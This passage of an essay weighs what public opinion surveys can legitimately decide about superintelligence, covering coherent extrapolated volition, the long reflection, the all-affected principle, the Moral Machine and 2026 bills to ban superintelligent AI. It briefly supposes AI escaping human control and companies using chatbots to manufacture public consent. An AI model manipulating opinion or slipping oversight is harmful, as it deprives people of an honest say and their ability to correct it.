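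In Particip-AI, participants were more likely to end up supporting a use of AI if they expected more harm from going without it, and less likely if they expected more benefit from going without it. The harms they expected from developing it had no clear link to their final answers. People who already liked an idea may have exaggerated what the world would lose without it, so we can't be sure that this consideration changed anyone's mind. Still, someone reflecting on superintelligence should consider what a world without it would be like, as well as what might go wrong if it came.

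A follow-up study of ten uses of AI suggests that some people's answers depend very little on such considerations. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people for their verdicts, their reasons and what would change their minds. The researchers used a language model to classify the answers. The most common condition for changing their minds was how well the AI worked (53 per cent), followed by its effects on society (42 per cent).

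An AI schoolteacher was the least popular use, with about 38 per cent in favour. It also had the most explanations that appealed to a rule, such as that children need a human touch, at 30 per cent. Evidence that an AI teaches well might persuade a parent who worries about mistakes, but probably not one who thinks teaching is a job for humans. Ruth's objection to merging could be a worry about what might go wrong or a rule of this kind.

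### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some thinkers have asked what people would want after far more reflection than a weekend allows. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, would give the task to a superintelligence:

1. The AI studies people to learn what they want and how they change their minds.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had developed further together.
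3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
4. It acts where they agree strongly enough, and needs less agreement to hold back from an action than to take it.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can correct that one false belief and reasonably conclude that the man would want box B. Predicting Ruth's considered view of merging is much harder, because the AI would have to work out how she would change after years of learning and spending time with different people.

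People also can't use the proposal to decide whether to build a superintelligence, because it requires one to make the prediction. If the AI concluded that humanity would, on reflection, have preferred a world without superintelligence, it could at best switch itself off.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord would have living people do the reflecting. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he suggested that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent catastrophes. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards start creating it. Ord calls the middle stage the long reflection. Most people could carry on with their ordinary lives during it, but humanity would have to avoid steps it couldn't undo. People might experiment with removable implants, for example, but not redesign every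 child's brain.

Somebody would have to restrain those who didn't want to wait. The economist Robin Hanson objects that this would take a powerful world government, which could itself do lasting damage. Ord's plan thus requires people to decide, at least provisionally, who governs before they have finished thinking about that question.

### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Under either proposal, people who reflect well may still disagree. At the 2023 forum, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (chatbots should not be human-like) to 10 (they should be). The Spanish average rose from 4.80 to 5.57, while the German average fell from 5.20 to 4.77. The gap between the highest and lowest averages among the four countries hardly changed, from 0.84 points before to 0.82 after. But Chang and colleagues found that the views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer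 together.

Decades of study have not brought ethicists to agreement, though perhaps everyone would converge with more time. If people remained divided after reflection, Yudkowsky's proposed AI, which would act on the wishes that informed people share, would have little to act on. People at the end of a long reflection would have to vote, and the result could be a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

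The outcome of reflection may also depend on the order in which people learn things. Ruth might favour merging if she first met people who loved their implants, and oppose it if she first met people who regretted them. If she would keep whichever view she formed first, even after hearing from both groups, she has two possible considered preferences. Researchers could test for this by giving groups the same material in different orders, and could then trust only the conclusions that most groups reached, but nobody could repeat a reflection that lasted centuries.

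Finally, someone must judge which changes count as improvements. Suppose an AI predicts that Ruth would welcome merging after a thousand years of study. She might reply that she would expect so much study to make her lose her values. Yudkowsky would use each person's own idea of who they wish to be, which is better than imposing a programmer's idea on everyone. But Ruth may wish to be both more open-minded and more faithful to her religion, and the AI would need a rule for choosing between these wishes when they conflict. A believer and a sceptic would choose different rules, and the designers couldn't leave the choice to the AI, a point Baum made about combining views.

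## What survey preferences can legitimately decide

Even if we knew exactly what everybody would want after years of reflection, we would still need to explain why developers and governments should do it. Campaigners often assume that they should. Hardin's press release quotes Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, as saying that nobody developing superintelligence has asked humanity whether it approves. FLI did ask, he says, and people "think it's unacceptable".

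The reasoning behind such claims has four steps:

1. People whom a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Superintelligence would affect everyone.
3. Surveys show what people want.
4. So developers and governments should do what the surveyed majority wants.

The conclusion is much stronger than the other steps support. Someone can have a say and still be outvoted, and answering a pollster's questions may not count as having a say.

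### Why people affected by superintelligence should have a say

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates the idea with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the stormier countries would have a complaint, because he changed their climate without asking them. A company that built a superintelligence would impose its choice on even more people.

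In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) defends a very broad version of the principle, which would include everyone whose interests would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. A narrower version is circular. We can't first work out whom a decision affects and then let those people make it, because whom it affects depends on what they decide. Goodin also thinks including too many people does no harm, because if people vote on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out.

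Being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to vote on it, though. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Goodin replies in his chapter of Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, that the principle of giving affected people a vote determines only who should vote on matters that ought to be settled by voting. Other principles determine which matters those are. Marriage isn't one of them because the woman's life is hers to run. A company can't claim the same right over a machine that might take control of everyone else's life, so this looks like a matter for public decision.

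It is also hard to deny that superintelligence would affect everyone, for better or worse, but a ban would affect people too. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that when Representative Ansari called for a ban after the midterms, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because medical research using AI might save his life. Those who would lose most from a ban can claim a say on the same grounds as those who fear superintelligence.

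Perhaps people with more at stake should also have more influence. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. If 60 people stand to gain a little from superintelligence and 40 stand to lose three times as much, this rule turns a 60–40 majority in favour into a 120–60 majority against. They also discuss a rule that gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them choose how to divide it among issues. The weighted rule is hard to use here because people disagree about the stakes. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would assign very different weights from someone who expects it to cure ageing, and a government couldn't choose between them without first settling much of the dispute that the vote was meant to resolve.

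### The people whom nobody asked

If everyone affected should have a say, then polls of American adults leave out most of those who should. The FLI poll that Aguirre describes as asking humanity had 2,000 respondents, all of them in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who gave the principle its best-known modern formulation, quoted a friend in Latin America who said half-seriously that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl found some wisdom in the remark, as Fung and Gray note, and the friend's argument is very strong when applied to superintelligence.

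An American majority has some authority over companies in the United States, just as a town may refuse to host a chemical plant even if neighbouring towns want the jobs. The town has less authority to approve a plant that would poison its neighbours' water. American opposition to superintelligence is therefore a better reason for the United States not to build it than American support would be for building it. The difference is one of degree, because refusing also affects people elsewhere, who may be counting on medicines that superintelligence could help develop.

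Pollsters also leave out children, who would probably live with superintelligence for longer than anyone else. Most democracies assume that parents vote with their children's interests in mind, and some theorists would give parents extra votes to represent their children. Goodin suspects that grandparents would be fairer guardians of those interests. Pollsters could at least ask parents what they want for their children and for themselves, and compare the answers.

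Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, whom Goodin calls "ontologically disenfranchised". He doubts that living relatives can stand in for them. If a new generation arrives every 30 years and everyone has two children, each of us will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. Goodin gives the figure as 256, but the correct figure, ten doublings, strengthens his point. Each of those descendants will also have about a thousand ancestors alive today, and no one can feel much special responsibility for a distant stranger whom she shares with a thousand others. Goodin would therefore protect future people through law, for example with a commissioner who can challenge a government that neglects them. Today's majority could abolish the commissioner, but he thinks that would be undemocratic.

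In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people who live several generations from now. One argument for this view is that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. If humanity builds superintelligence, the people alive in 2400 will be different from those who would have lived otherwise. The decision can't have made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. Still, most of us would think it wrong for a government to hand power to a tyrannical AI and so create a world of miserable people, even if none of them could have had a better life. Whether or not Tännsjö is right, a survey of living adults can't show what future people would accept.

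The principle is about interests, so it also covers AIs if they have any. Most people would say that depends on whether AIs can suffer or enjoy anything. An AI might, like a small child, feel pain without understanding politics, and it would then need a guardian rather than a vote. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026 would have a federal agency oversee the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. If such a system could suffer, destroying it would directly affect its interests.

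We can't simply trust those who have a vote to judge who else deserves one. Goodin recalls that middle-class men in Britain, having won the vote in 1832, were slow to extend it to workers. Humans deciding on the standing of AIs would have an even stronger interest in the answer, because they would own the AIs.

### Why a poll is not a vote

Surveys show that large majorities of Americans favour caution and human control, even when the questions are worded differently, and it would be wrong to ignore that. They are much less informative about which lasting arrangement people would choose, partly because answers are hard to interpret when each option combines several features and the ideas are unfamiliar.

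Even a perfect survey that found 60 per cent in favour of an arrangement would lack things that give a vote its authority. Before a referendum, everyone entitled to vote knows that it is coming, both sides can campaign, and the law sets out what will happen if either side wins. A survey respondent has no reason to think that her answer will bind anybody, so she may tick "never" to send companies a message even if she doesn't want that outcome.

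A good survey sample often represents the public better than an election does, because American midterms often draw fewer than half of those eligible, and the people who stay home differ from those who vote. But accuracy doesn't give a poll the authority to decide anything, just as a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. A randomly chosen body such as a jury can have authority, but only because a law that the whole public can change gives it a task and its members know what they are deciding.

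Even a proper vote has limits, and Goodin argues that some of them come from democracy itself. We count votes because each person's interests matter, and for the same reason we shouldn't count votes in favour of genocide. A majority that wanted everyone to merge with machines could fund the surgery for volunteers but couldn't legitimately force it on everyone else. Goodin also thinks democracies have reason to require more than a simple majority for big decisions such as changing a constitution, and choosing a long-run future with AI would be among the biggest.

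He adds that one electorate has no right to bind the next, and compares this with John Stuart Mill's view that respect for a person's choices gives us no reason to respect her choice to sell herself into slavery. Suppose 55 per cent of people vote in 2030 to hand government permanently to an AI, and by 2040 55 per cent regret it. The later majority no longer has the power to decide. If the country had voted to wait, voters in 2040 could still have chosen either way. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because the man with lung cancer may not live to 2040. His death would be terrible, but it would not take the decision away from later voters.

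### If companies decide by default

The best reply to all these doubts is that ignoring surveys leaves the decision to the companies now building ever more capable AI, not to some wiser body. Their executives have asked far fewer people than any pollster. Sanders complains in Walker (2026), *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, that the future of humanity is in the hands of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Even an imperfect sample of 2,000 people includes some from outside the industry, such as nurses and farmers.

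This is a strong argument against letting companies decide alone, but a weaker one for obeying polls, because the public can also take part through legislation, referendums and citizens' assemblies. Americans also elected a president and a Congress that could have stopped the companies and didn't. A defender of the administration could say that winning election gives its policy more authority than any survey.

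Elections give politicians only a vague mandate. Voting for a candidate because of his views on taxes doesn't mean approving of his views on superintelligence. When politicians claim that the public supports them on AI, a survey about AI is better evidence than an election that was mostly about other things. The survey can show that the claim is false, though it has no power to replace the policy.

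### How politicians used polls in 2026

The bill behind Ansari's demands came from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Besides the pause and the ban, it would create a federal department for AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Sanders as asking whether we want a superintelligence that could act "independently of human control" and answering, "I don't think we do." He seems to be right, since few respondents in any poll have wanted AI to escape human control.

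Support for the bill as a whole doesn't establish support for its details. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the 68% support on 10 September, a week after the sponsors announced the proposal. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders didn't formally introduce it in the Senate until 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later. A single figure for a package also can't show whether the pause, the department or the ban attracted people, or how they feel about prison sentences of up to 20 years or about dissolving companies that break the law.

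The ban may also cover more than people mean when they tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence. MeriTalk quotes a summary of the bill under which an AI would count as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. The Standard describes a higher threshold, AI that *surpasses* people in most fields, along with any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. Fewer people in FLI's 2025 poll said "never" to expert-level AI than to superhuman AI, so some who oppose an AI that outperforms all of humanity may accept one that only matches a competent lawyer, doctor and engineer.

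The Trump administration was plainly not following public opinion on the speed of AI development. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that about two thirds of Americans held that view in autumn 2026. The administration's Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes national security measures. Tom's Hardware reports that the administration sees AI as a race against China and that company executives promised at the White House to police themselves.

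Elected leaders can legitimately defy polls if they believe the public has overlooked something. The administration could argue that slowing down would only let China build superintelligence first. But it must make that argument to the public and address the evidence against it, including the possibility that China would agree to slow down too.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Before the election, Mousicos had written that superintelligence could influence how people voted. We can't tell from the result how much it did, or whether those voters wanted this bill. The local ballot measures on data centres were authorised votes with legal effect, but even they decided only what companies could build in particular places.

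### "Strong public buy-in"

FLI's 2025 statement gives public opinion a more limited role. It requires both "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus on safety before the prohibition on superintelligence is lifted (reproduced in plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*). If 90 per cent of people wanted superintelligence but scientists thought it would probably escape control, the prohibition would stay.

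Public buy-in can be treated like a patient's consent to surgery, as necessary but not sufficient. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, nor perform an operation that will probably kill the patient, even if the patient is eager to have it. Treating buy-in this way avoids the worst problem with the mandate argument, because a majority can't authorise something dangerous just by wanting it.

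But unlike a single patient, who can speak for herself, "the public" has to be defined and counted. The statement doesn't specify whether it means Americans or everyone, how much support is "strong", or who would measure it. Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent and true support is 58. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people would show at least 60 per cent about one time in ten. A company that commissioned ten such polls and published the best would have about a 65 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. An independent body would therefore have to run the surveys, with wording that supporters and opponents both accept, and require strong support more than once over several years.

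A demanding threshold also gives power to a minority. If buy-in means support from two thirds of the public, 34 per cent can keep the prohibition in place forever, even for people dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. Whether this is unfair to the other 66 per cent depends mostly on how much risk remains once scientists agree that development would be safe. If little remained, the case for letting a third of the public block development would be much weaker, though people might still object to living under a superior intelligence at all.

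Companies could also use their chatbots to manufacture consent, the kind of manipulation Baum warned about. For that reason, and because a poll isn't a vote, it would be better if buy-in meant a decision by legislature or referendum, with surveys used to check whether the decision had real public support. FLI's statement is compatible with this reading.

### The precedent of the Moral Machine

Researchers have already tried to learn how a machine should behave from the preferences of large numbers of people. In 2016 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors chose between two outcomes, such as the car killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing its two young passengers. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status,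 and whether they were crossing legally.

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, using almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also tended to spare executives over homeless people, and spared dogs slightly more often than criminals. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

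Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from about 1.3 million of these people to build a voting system. It predicted how each person would judge a new dilemma and combined the predictions to choose what the car should do. They offered it as a proof of concept, but it shows how a developer could turn a survey directly into a rule for a machine.

Majority preference shouldn't decide whom a self-driving car sacrifices. A car that ran over homeless people to save executives would be monstrous even if most people had voted for it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by personal features such as age or sex, so it rejected even the popular preference for saving the young. The visitors were also volunteers, and disproportionately young, male and educated, so the elderly, whom the car would sacrifice more often, had less influence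 than their share of the population warranted.

Some of the most troubling results may have come from how the questions were asked. Visitors who thought a car should ignore social status could not say so in a single dilemma. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people answer that cars should treat both sides equally, most did so for traits such as sex and social status. The forced choice had made people look more willing to discriminate than they were. Surveys about superintelligence could mislead a developer in the same way if they asked whether humans or AIs should rule and left out the option of sharing power.

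Awad and colleagues argued that officials who refuse to give children priority should be ready to explain why, and to face public anger when a self-driving car kills a child. They didn't say that governments should copy the survey answers. This is a sensible use of a survey, because officials learn which of their decisions will need the most defending and can still decide that discriminating by age is wrong.

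The comparison understates the difficulty with superintelligence, because engineers can change a car's rules if they turn out badly, but people might not be able to change the rules of an AI that governs them.

### Gabriel on fair principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in his 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into AI. His reason is that people disagree deeply about morality and would reasonably resent having somebody else's view imposed on them.

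He discusses several ways to find them. People might already agree on some principles for different reasons, as when a Christian and an atheist both oppose torture. They might ask which principles they would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Or they might combine their views through voting or another fair procedure.

Agreement for different reasons could support a good deal of human control over AI. A priest may want that control because he thinks God gave humans responsibility for the world, and an engineer because she knows that software has bugs. Both can demand a working off-switch without sharing each other's reasons. Such agreement is much less likely on replacing humanity, which some people regard as progress and others as the worst crime imaginable.

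Rawls's test would help correct for the narrowness of surveys. A person who didn't know whether she would turn out to be an American executive, a child in Lagos or someone born in 2150 would be reluctant to risk the whole future for faster growth today. But we would have to decide whether she might also turn out to be an AI. If she might, she would think much harder about when humans may delete one. We can't settle this by appealing to fairness, because we first need to know who is entitled to fair treatment.

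Surveys are still needed under Gabriel's approach. A philosopher who claims that everyone could accept a principle may only be describing what he and his friends accept. If a survey finds that most people in several countries reject the principle, he should at least find out why, because they may have a good objection.

### What preferences can and cannot settle

Survey preferences can shift the burden of proof. When about eight in ten people want humans to stay in control, a company that plans to build an AI nobody can shut down should have to justify doing so, even if its critics can't prove that disaster is certain. The company could in principle meet this burden, so the survey doesn't settle whether it may build the AI.

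Survey preferences can also support a temporary veto. If much of the public objects to something irreversible, a government has good reason to stop it for a fixed period and then ask again. Stopping for a few years requires less certainty than stopping forever, and much less than going ahead with something that nobody can undo. If the technology would have saved lives, people will die because of the delay, so the government should use the time to find out whether the objections are justified.

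Surveys can reveal disagreements that leaders would otherwise miss. If the American government proposed international rules because its own experts favored them, it would want to know that Chinese respondents in one experiment preferred national rules. It might then look for rules that each country could write and enforce itself while other countries checked that it did so.

Finally, preferences can decide among options that are all permissible. Suppose safe AI makes a country rich without violating anyone's rights, and people can take the gains as higher incomes or shorter working weeks. No deeper fact determines which is right, and if most people want one of them, that is an excellent reason to choose it.

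Other questions don't depend on how many people want something, such as whether an off-switch for superintelligence would work if voters demanded one. If such a system can't be controlled, a majority that wants both superintelligence and human control can't have both, and somebody will have to ask that majority which it would give up.

A survey also can't settle whether an AI can suffer, just as it couldn't settle whether fish feel pain. If an AI does suffer, it does so even if most people believe it can't. Legislators will still have to write laws before scientists and philosophers agree, as they did for animals, and what the public will tolerate may reasonably affect those laws.

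Survey respondents can't waive the rights of people who weren't surveyed. An adult in Ohio may accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction for herself in return for a chance of living to 200, but she has no authority to accept it for a child in Peru.

### A majority for AI successors and a majority for human control

If a flawless worldwide survey found that 60 per cent of people favoured AIs replacing humanity, the result would be astonishing and the idea would deserve a serious hearing. But the result wouldn't give anyone the right to carry out the replacement. If replacement meant killing people, the other 40 per cent would have a right to refuse, as would any supporter who changed their mind, even at the last moment. If it meant that people gradually stopped having children, the 60 per cent could choose that for themselves but couldn't forbid others to have families.

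These objections would still hold if the majority were 99 per cent, though unanimity would remove some of them. If every living person freely decided to have no more children, they would violate nobody's right to have a family, and on Tännsjö's view they wouldn't harm distant future people either. The decision could still be a catastrophe, because the machines that succeeded humanity might feel nothing, and life could then go neither well nor badly for them. Wider support for the decision would not make that less likely.

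Suppose that 90 per cent of people wanted humans to keep control of AI permanently. That would give governments a very strong reason to stop companies from building anything that humans couldn't override. Control also keeps later choices open, since people who can switch AIs off in 2050 can still decide in 2060 to give them more freedom. Today's voters can require control now, but they have no right to make it permanent, because that would decide the question for their grandchildren.

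The 90 per cent majority would also not settle which humans should hold the off-switch, or whether they could make it work on a superintelligence. If they couldn't, the most natural way to respect the majority's preference would be not to build a superintelligence. If sentient AIs existed, that preference would give humans no right to mistreat them. Humans might still be justified in keeping control for a time, because a mistake about a powerful AI's intentions could be fatal, but they would have to look for ways to give up some of that control as the danger fell.

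The size of the majorities matters less than one might expect. Even if 90 per cent of people wanted AI successors and only 60 per cent wanted human control, the 90 per cent couldn't legitimately impose an end to humanity on the rest, but the 60 per cent would still have a good case for temporarily banning the development of AI that nobody could switch off.
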